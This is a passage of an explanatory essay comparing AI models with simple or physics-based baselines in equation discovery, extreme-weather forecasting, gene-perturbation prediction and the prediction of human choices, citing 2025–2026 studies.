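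Gallo and colleagues calculate whether the data can distinguish the candidate laws. They list the candidate terms, here 1/r² and r, and form a matrix M whose entries are the average products of each pair of terms over the observed states. On the circle at distance 1, every entry is 1, and the eigenvalues of M (the numbers that describe how strongly it stretches space in its main directions) are 2 and 0. A zero eigenvalue means that some combination of the terms equals zero at every observed state, so the data can't show whether the law includes it. If half the observations come from a circle at distance 2, the smaller eigenvalue rises to about 0.28, and the data can separate the two laws. A researcher can do this calculation before fitting a model, but she needs a list of candidate terms, and the calculation won't reveal whether the true term is missing from that list.

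That happened in one of the team's experiments. They removed every correct term from the list that a standard equation-finding program could use, then ran the program on data from a simple model of the atmosphere. On two of five trajectories from one gently repeating regime, it still found equations that predicted held-out data perfectly.

One advantage of an explicit law is that anyone can test it on new cases. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a method that recovered the inverse-square law from the motion of 308 asteroids without assuming its form. The law also held for 31 asteroids kept out of the fitting. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language-model agents study invented worlds and write down the laws they infer. In one world, an agent correctly found that gravity weakened as 1/r but missed a steady northward push on everything. Graders who knew that world's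 rules could easily see the omission. Someone who didn't know the rules could still have noticed that objects kept drifting north of the positions predicted by the agent's law.

Such errors can reveal a missing force before anyone identifies it. *Introducing SINFONIA* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid an extra force in simulated orbits. They recovered its strength to within 0.1% when their model allowed for that type of force. When the model didn't, the fit returned physically impossible values and left errors far larger than the method normally makes. The researchers could tell that those errors were too large because they had an accurate theory of the rest of the motion, which a biologist studying gene responses does not have.

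## Weather forecasts: good on most days, worse on record-breaking ones

Meteorologists have used computers to forecast the weather for more than half a century. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from the best available estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It solves the equations of motion to find the values a short time later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The model can only approximate processes smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that such models have gained roughly one day of useful forecast per decade.

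An AI weather model does without the equations. Its developers give a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one time, x(t), and train it to output the state a few hours later, often six:

x(t + 6 hours) ≈ M(x(t)).

For a ten-day forecast, the network applies M forty times, using each output as the next input. The training data come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model.

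These networks soon outperformed physics models on most standard scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained AI model is 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as a leading physics model. An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics model needs a supercomputer, so each AI forecast also uses much less energy.

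### A test made only of records

The standard scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test year, so rare events hardly affect them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, built a test out of records alone. For each land cell s in ERA5's grid (about 28 kilometres across at the equator) and each calendar month m, they found the highest temperature in the years that most of the AI models had trained on:

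r(s, m) = highest x(s, t) for any time t in month m, 1979–2017.

Any later temperature above r(s, m) counted as a heat record, so an exceptionally warm January day could qualify. Cold and wind records had equivalent definitions. The year 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each combination of grid cell and time counts separately, so a single heatwave could contribute thousands of records.

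The test covered 244,450 cells twice a day, and only about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's squared error were ten times larger on those readings than on the rest, its overall average would rise by less than 1%. Global warming is a distribution shift that makes heat records more common, but they are still too rare for errors on them to change the usual scores much.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

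The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records regardless of the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

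The paper adds that the AI models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. It bases this on correlations between the models' forecasts of records, but accurate forecasts would also be correlated. Still, the models' errors on records were mostly in the same direction, so a forecaster who doubted one of these AI models would have gained little by consulting another.

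### When the outcome selects the test cases

A test that includes only record-breaking days rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will look excellent, because the test leaves out all the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell also makes the best possible forecasts look too cautious. Suppose that, given everything that can be known on Monday, Thursday's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and that the record is 41 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 40 °C. If the record is broken, the temperature must be 42 or 44 °C, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on average. If the record is broken by more than 2 degrees, the temperature must be 44 °C, so the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the margin even though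 no better forecast was possible on Monday. Developers often train AI models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, so the growing shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found does not by itself show that the models have a cap.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran several checks. Errors over all days showed no sign that any model's forecasts were generally too extreme. For any given share of actual records caught, HRES raised fewer false alarms than the AI models. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which HRES and a version of GraphCast both predicted a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

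Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES is a single run of a physics model and not an average, so the two kinds of forecast are made for different purposes. This difference explains why the AI models underpredicted records, but not why HRES underpredicted them less. In the Thursday example, a run that picked one of the five temperatures at random would also forecast 40 °C on average, and on record days it would fall short by the same 3 degrees.

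The choice of reference data may account for part of the difference. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same reference, either ERA5 or the operational analysis. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

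In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues used only the operational analysis as the reference, and HRES did better there too. That reference tends to favour HRES, although developers had also tuned one of the AI models on it. The wind finding is therefore considerably more secure than the temperature finding.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model fails because its training data lacked similar events, which comparisons between finished models can't show. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and removed from its training data every state of the atmosphere in which air pressure at sea level anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the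 training data. As a control, the team trained other copies on a dataset of the same size, made by deleting atmospheric states at random while keeping the strong cyclones.

They then tested the copies on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5, the strongest class. Copies trained on strong cyclones forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Copies trained without strong cyclones rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. If a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, these copies predicted that it would weaken. The control copies did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause these errors.

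All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong storms. A forecasting centre that checked only the usual scores would have seen no sign of a problem, and would have told people to expect a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

The team also trained copies of the network without the strong cyclones from one ocean at a time. These copies forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than copies trained on no strong cyclones, so the network could apply what it had learned in the Atlantic to the Pacific, and vice versa. It could not apply to tropical cyclones what it had learned from the deep winter storms of higher latitudes, which remained in every training set. The pressure in those winter storms falls just as low, but they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get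 theirs from the heat released by condensing water.

Close to the storm's centre, even the copies trained on the full data produced winds and pressures that lacked a balance of forces found in real cyclones. They had evidently learned to forecast strong storms without learning this balance. The experiment covers one older model and one kind of weather because training the 25 copies it needed was already expensive.

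### The 2024 rain in Dubai

In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in twelve hours. The flooding caused about $3 billion in insured losses, and five people reportedly died. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined how well three AI models could forecast the event. The most rain in the models' training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, both forecast a peak above 50 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 40. FuXi had the right time and place, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 millimetres.

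The researchers think the models forecast the Dubai rain by drawing on similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The rain came from a type of storm common across the northern hemisphere, and the training data included many that had brought as much rain or more to other places. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker local storms. They did not retrain GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms, which would have been very expensive, so their evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the event well.

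Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. Zhang and colleagues compared each grid cell only with its own past, so their test mixes records that had close precedents elsewhere with records that had none. AI models may do much worse on records without precedents than the average for all records suggests.

### Newer models that forecast a range

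GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. Newer AI models produce an ensemble, which is a set of dozens of plausible forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the forecast chance of breaking it is 20%. An ensemble can therefore warn of a record even when the average of its forecasts is below that record. But Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same past weather as the older ones.

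Two preprints from October 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat records in 2022. They used the Brier score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed records. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. They also tested a version of the physics ensemble in which a simple formula adjusts the average and spread at each place, based on errors from earlier years.

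| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | Heat records above every member of the ensemble, across lead times of up to five days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (also Google's) | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles did best overall, but the correction alone achieved more than half of their improvement in the Brier score and caught about as many records, partly by forecasting records too often. Much of the physics ensemble's weakness on heat therefore seems to come from easily fixed local errors. When the team used measurements from 5,778 weather stations as the reference, the AI ensembles still led, but by less, and about half of the records were hotter than any of their members had forecast.

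Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather and also found them better than the physics ensemble on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. On wind, three were better at the record threshold and one was clearly worse. Two of those three lost their lead on the most extreme winds ten days ahead. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat at two days came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms, which is useful because people stop heeding warnings that prove wrong, but it was no better at forecasting the records that did occur. Only 28 cases were far beyond the old heat record, too few to say much about the most dangerous events.

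Wind also remains a problem in tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cyclones scored from 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones added a database of historical cyclones to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's forecasts of both track and strength are as good as those leading models make a day or more later. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, in which performance depended on the strong storms in the training data.

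Messori and colleagues report that hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with a physics model, show some of the largest and most consistent gains on extreme weather. They conclude that physics models are still better on record-breaking events, but their review excluded preprints. The two October results make that conclusion doubtful for heat, though both are based on a single year and neither tests rainfall.

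### Running both kinds of model

Some major forecasting centres already use AI models alongside physics models, the researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Carbon Brief (Tandon 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). ECMWF has developed one of each. Both can start from the same estimate of current conditions, which makes them easy to compare. If only one forecasts a record, forecasters know to look more closely. AI models run so quickly that adding one takes little extra computing. A hospital can similarly run a model without using its predictions in care, but it seldom has a second forecast as good as HRES for comparison.

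Which forecast is more useful depends partly on the user. A town should act on a warning if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance of the event, L is the loss that acting would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind extremes in which HRES caught more of the events and AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore worth more to users who could protect themselves cheaply, and AIFS to those for whom protection was expensive.

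In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying solely on AI in high-risk applications. Another reason to keep physics models running is that they help to produce the AI models' training data and usually their starting conditions, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. A few newer AI models forecast directly from observations, but a centre that shut down its physics model to save money would still lose its main means of checking the replacement.

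The physics model HRES predicted record winds more accurately than GraphCast, even though the AI models' starting data included observations from a few hours later. Some of GraphCast's error was therefore avoidable. Without a physics model for comparison, Zhang and colleagues could have measured that error, but they could not have ruled out that record winds might simply be that hard to predict.

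Theory also helped produce the list of records, since ERA5 uses a physics model to estimate the weather where there are no instruments. That list is uncertain. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Weather stations can settle some of these disagreements, but many regions have few stations.

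## Cell responses to gene changes: large models against simple sums

Biologists have no physics model that predicts how a cell will respond to a gene change. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and it makes many RNA copies of some and few or none of others. The number of copies is a measure of the gene's activity. Many genes affect the activity of others, so switching one off can change the activity of dozens or hundreds more.

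In a Perturb-seq experiment, a laboratory uses the molecular tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in thousands of cells, a change biologists call a perturbation. It then counts the RNA in each cell. Averaging these counts over all the cells with the same perturbation gives an expression profile, which lists the activity levels of thousands of genes. The task is to predict the profile for a perturbation that nobody has tried.

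Accurate predictions of how cells respond to gene changes would be valuable because there are far too many experiments to run. Twenty thousand genes form almost 200 million pairs, and each pair may behave differently in every type of cell. Drugs also perturb cells, with the aim of moving diseased cells towards a healthy state. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* attributes the failure of most drugs in trials to weak effects or side effects. With an accurate model, researchers could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the best in the laboratory. They could also study cells they can't easily perturb, such as rare types that don't multiply outside the body.

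### Learning from undisturbed cells

Developers of single-cell foundation models typically give a transformer the gene activity levels of millions of unperturbed cells, hide some of the values, and train it to predict them from the rest. They hope that a model that does this well has learned which genes control which. They then fine-tune the model on data from perturbation experiments. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes a common way to simulate switching off a gene, which is to set its value to zero and read off the model's predictions for the other genes.

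A model trained on undisturbed cells may not learn how genes affect one another. Suppose gene C raises the activity of both A and B. Across millions of cells, A and B will rise and fall together, so a network can predict B very accurately from A. But switching off A would not change B, and only an intervention would reveal this. The fine-tuning data do contain interventions, but usually only a few hundred to a few thousand.

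### Adding two measurements together

Two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, came with claims that they could predict the effects of gene changes. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested both, three other foundation models (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two smaller deep networks (GEARS and CPA). Because scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for the task, the team added a simple final step to turn their outputs into gene activity levels.

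The data came from an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together, in a line of leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single changes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. For comparison they used an additive rule,

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0,

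where y_0 is a measured gene's activity in unperturbed cells, y_A and y_B are its activities after each single change, and ŷ_AB is the prediction for both changes together. If the activity is 2.0 in unperturbed cells, 2.6 after changing gene A and 1.7 after changing gene B, the rule adds the effects of +0.6 and −0.3 and predicts 2.3. If the laboratory then observes 3.1, the two changes have an interaction of 0.8. The activities are logarithms, so adding effects is the same as multiplying amounts of RNA.

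All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The team measured error as

√[Σ (ŷ_g − y_g)²],

summed over the 1,000 genes that were most active in unperturbed cells. The rule used no data on pairs at all, while the models had trained on 62 of them.

The additive rule cannot predict any interaction, but interactions are uncommon. The team found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. For most of the rest, adding the single effects gives nearly the right answer. A model could have matched the rule by learning to add effects that were in its training data, but none of the models did so reliably.

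A biologist would want such a model mainly for the other 4%. The additive rule can't identify interactions, so the team compared the models with a cruder rule, which always predicts the same gene activity as in unperturbed cells. This "no change" rule assumes that the two single effects will cancel, so it implies an interaction wherever their sum is large. None of the models found interactions better than this rule did.

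The rule does fairly well because most interactions are what biologists call buffering, in which the combined effect is smaller than the sum. If two changes each raise a gene's activity by 0.5, a combined rise of 0.7 is buffering and a rise of 1.4 is synergy. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of all readings and synergy for only 0.6%. The deep networks seldom predicted synergy and were usually wrong when they did.

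One possible reason is that, for most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever genes had been turned up. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied more, but still much less than the responses of real cells.

### Genes that nobody has switched off before

The additive rule needs a measurement of each single change. For a gene that no one in the training experiments had perturbed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model instead:

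Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b.

Y is a table of measured activities, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b contains each measured gene's average over the training perturbations. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, which a standard statistical method (principal component analysis) extracts from how the gene's activity varied across the training experiments. P contains the same ten numbers for each perturbed gene. The team then chose W, a ten-by-ten table of weights, to make the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible, with a small penalty on large weights.

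To predict the effect of perturbing a new gene, the team looked up its ten numbers in G and put them in place of P. If the new gene rose and fell with gene X in earlier experiments, the model predicts that switching it off will have much the same effect as switching off X. The method has 100 fitted weights, which a computer can solve for directly. An even simpler baseline used b alone, which gives the same prediction for every gene.

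The team tested both on three datasets in which biologists had turned genes down one at a time. None of the deep networks consistently beat the linear model, or even the average. (scFoundation and CPA took no part, because most of the genes scFoundation requires were missing from the data and CPA was not built for unseen genes.)

The team also used the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in training as G in the linear model. This beat the average but did not consistently beat using the ten numbers from the training experiments. Only a linear model that took P from perturbation experiments on a different cell line consistently came out ahead. Data from millions of undisturbed cells therefore helped little, and less than data from a modest number of interventions, as the example with genes A, B and C would suggest.

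Benchmarks by outsiders can be wrong because the outsiders run a model badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the benchmark code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the team reported the original ones. The team limited fine-tuning to three days per model and used only four datasets, all from cell lines whose genes may behave unusually. But other studies have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, describes a simple baseline that beat the best deep networks. *Systema* reports that plain averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

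Earlier papers had reported success partly because they used weaker comparisons. For unseen single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, the "no change" rule, and a method that passes effects along an estimated network of genes, but not with the average response. The scGPT paper did include a linear model, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think its setup made it predict no change for every unseen gene.

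### What counts as a good prediction

Defenders of the large models reply that an error averaged over a thousand genes hides what matters, since most genes barely respond to a given change. They have a fair point about averages, and in slides for an industry workshop, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) acknowledge that noise can dominate a score that covers every gene. But scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out every gene that stayed the same, so a model isn't penalized for predicting changes that didn't happen. A user also can't identify those genes until she has done the experiment. The team had also tried several sets of genes and a score based on correlation, and the additive rule still outperformed the large models.

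The correlation score has a problem that makes weak models look strong. Cells often respond to very different perturbations in a similar way, for example with a general stress reaction. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) measures this as

systematic variation = average over p of cos(δ_p, δ̄),

where δ_p is the list of changes that perturbation p causes, δ̄ is the average of those lists, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. When systematic variation is high, a model can correlate well with the truth without any information about which gene was switched off.

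In an invented example with four measured genes, perturbations on average raise the first two genes by 1 and lower the other two by 1.

| | Changes from unperturbed cells | Correlation with the truth | Correlation after subtracting the average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| True response to one perturbation | +1.3, +0.7, −0.9, −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always predict the average | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.98 | None (nothing left to compare) |
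| Model that gets every specific difference backwards | +0.7, +1.3, −1.1, −0.9 | 0.90 | −1 |

A developer who saw only the 0.90 would think the model in the third row was good. Some newer papers, including *scDFM* (2026), which introduces a new deep network, therefore also report correlations measured relative to the average response.

Other metrics do change the order of the models. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no model led throughout. Two models whose descriptions of genes come from text did well at identifying responding genes in two smaller datasets, while CellPLM, a model trained on cells, held up better in a much larger one. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends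 choosing the metric to suit the application, which seems right, since a chemist who wants to raise the level of one protein on a tumour doesn't need accurate predictions for the other 19,999 genes. But a developer who can choose among a dozen metrics after seeing the results can usually find one that favours her model.

### A public competition

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, hoping to repeat what CASP had done for protein structures. Its scientists reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells, and withheld some of the results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

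Arc scored the models in three ways. The first score measured whether each predicted profile was closer to its own true profile than to those of other perturbations. The second measured whether the model had identified the right genes as raised or lowered. The third was the average error across all genes, and on this almost every model did worse than the baseline. The leaderboard did not penalize this, so the leading teams ignored the third score and worked on the other two.

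Participants then found they could raise the score for telling perturbations apart by exaggerating their predicted changes. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that simple transformations of random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. Arc replies that a team still needed real biological signal to identify the right genes and so finish near the top.

The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a foundation model with ordinary statistics. The team told Arc that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines", so it gave its network each gene's average activity and how often the gene had changed in the training data. The third-placed method was statistical and combined measurements from other cell lines.

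Arc also added a prize for the best average rank on seven scores, which would be harder to exploit. Altos Labs won it with a deep network trained on about 7 million cells. This is some evidence for deep learning, although a rank among competitors does not show that a model beat the baseline. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that the company's team, Mean Predictors, came third for the same prize using averaged profiles instead of single cells.

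### The harder task of 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the second round, in which teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which Arc released no perturbation data. Arc gave them only the unperturbed state of each line and a list of genes, though they could train on any data from elsewhere. Arc ranked entries on six metrics.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports the results of Arc's virtual cell competition and summarises Arc's analysis. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira scored 0.3263.

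Other laboratories had already perturbed nearly all of the 300 test genes in other cells, 277 of them in the leukaemia line and 298 in two further lines. The leading teams started from such measurements and adjusted them to the new cells. Even Xaira, whose foundation model had been trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with existing experiments and corrected it statistically. FlowState used no pretrained foundation model and spent much of its effort making 222 public datasets comparable. Illumina gives much of the credit to its own collection of perturbation experiments from more than 200 cell lines.

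Predicting a cell's response by copying it from other cells works only to the extent that cells respond alike. Arc compared responses to the same gene change in different cell lines. The measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by ten leading models had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, who sits on Arc's AI advisory board, said the models did not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

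The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly altered 22 to 44 genes in the validation data, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Even if a list of 500 included all 44 real ones, more than nine in ten of its entries would be wrong, and a biologist who followed it up would spend most of her budget on genes that had not responded. As with record-breaking weather, the models did worst where the changes were largest. Their performance was clearly worse in a brain tumour line, where perturbations altered a median of 102 genes, than in the other two test lines, where the medians were 25 and 32.

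Funders have concluded that the field needs more experiments. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (October 2026) announced $1.8 billion for biological data and measurement technology, including data on how cells of many more types respond to interventions. Larger datasets may not be enough, because many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, according to a press release from Cellular Intelligence, a company whose co-founder helped lead a study of the problem.

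### Models that start with biological knowledge

Some newer models use established biological facts. *TxPert* acknowledges that earlier deep models sometimes did worse than untrained baselines, and builds in known biochemical relationships between genes. For example, if two proteins work in the same molecular machine, switching off the gene for either one is likely to have a similar effect.

The strongest claim so far comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. It describes a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned on 15,905 perturbations. For a gene change, the model's input includes a description of the gene's known protein partners. The model predicts only how a response differs from the average response,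 so repeating the average gives it no advantage.

Repeated experiments agree only in part, so even a perfect model could not match a measured profile exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore report results as a share of what is achievable. Across 32 held-out settings, CellGemma recovered 49%, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. If these figures hold up, a large model has beaten the average by a clear margin, which no earlier model of that breadth had done as of December 2026. CellGemma's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the history of GEARS and scGPT is a good reason to wait for outsiders to repeat it.

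The team also tested CellGemma prospectively, using it to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would raise the level of a protein called GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells. CAR T cells are immune cells engineered to attack cells carrying a particular protein, and they can miss tumour cells that carry too little of it. In the laboratory, some compounds absent from the training data did raise GPNMB levels, and the CAR T cells then killed more of the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. As with the antibiotics, a wrong suggestion wastes only an assay. The model's value depends on how many more hits it produces than a chemist's own choices would.

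Simple methods have improved too. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Zelezniak, 2026) splits each response into a part that perturbations share and a part specific to the gene. This linear method predicted responses in unseen cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge, and a version of it can adapt to a new cell line after as few as ten measured perturbations. The comparison doesn't show whether the method could match CellGemma, but it suggests that prior knowledge and relevant experiments have so far contributed more than network size.

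### What a trusting researcher would have lost

A biologist in 2024 might have wanted to find two genes whose combined effect on a tumour cell is much stronger than the sum of their separate effects. She could not test millions of pairs, so she might have used one of the deep networks to choose 50. Since the networks' predictions of synergy were usually wrong, most of her experiments would have given about the result she could have calculated by adding the separate effects. She would have lost months of work and the cost of the experiments, but no patient would have been harmed.

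She would also have missed the pairs that the network ranked low, and never found out about them. If one of them could have led to a treatment, patients would have waited longer for it without anyone knowing. Even 50 disappointing results would not have given her much reason to blame the network, because most ideas in drug research fail anyway.

No theory would have let a biologist foresee this problem. When a co-folding model puts two atoms in the same place, a chemist can see that the structure is impossible, and a meteorologist can check whether the winds in a predicted cyclone balance its pressure. A biologist looking at a predicted expression profile can be fairly sure that a gene she has turned down should be less active. She may recognise a few other expected changes, but she has no law that rules out most of the remaining combinations. A model that always predicts the average response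 is particularly hard to catch by inspection, because its output is an average of real cells and so looks natural. Comparing the models with the additive rule and the average exposed the problem without any theory of the cell, and the models' developers could have calculated both from data they already had.

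## Human choices: a model that predicts behaviour without a theory of it

Psychology, like cell biology, has weak theory. Psychologists have many small models, each made for one kind of experiment, rather than one general account of behaviour. Prospect theory, one of the most influential, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn, plan or explore. The findings are often insecure too, since laboratories that repeat a published experiment frequently fail to get the original result.

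In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Centaur, on many kinds of experiment. They claim that it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

### Ten million choices written out as text

The team built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices. They turned every session into a written transcript. Each transcript starts with the instructions, for example to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and then lists each choice and its result, such as pressing C and losing 8 points.

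Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B with extra parameters added, equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. Its developers trained only the extra parameters, for about five days on one graphics processor, to predict each participant's next choice. The model's input is the transcript up to that point, including all of the participant's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues scored predictions with the average negative log-likelihood,

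score = −(1/T) × Σ ln p_t,

where T is the number of choices and p_t is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made on trial t. Lower is better. When there are two options, random guessing scores 0.69 and perfect foresight scores 0.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

The team kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. It also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

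| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. This lead was moderate, but Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the team had a specialised model.

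Part of Centaur's lead comes from how the team ran the comparison. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to one person's choices and then test it on that person's other choices. Here the specialised models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur was tested on the same new people, but it could adapt to each of them using the earlier choices in the transcript. Even Llama, with no psychological training, came close to the specialised models.

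The test of the new cover story used an experiment in which people choose a vehicle, arrive at one of two places and make a second choice there in search of a reward. Psych-101 contained a version with spaceships and planets, and the test version had magic carpets. Centaur's lead over the specialised model was largest with three slot machines. The specialised model did little better there than random guessing, which would score 1.10, so the comparison with Llama is more informative.

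The team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur also did well in six other experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur's extra training did not include these tasks, although the text Meta used to train Llama may have described some of them.

### Finding a rule that people can read

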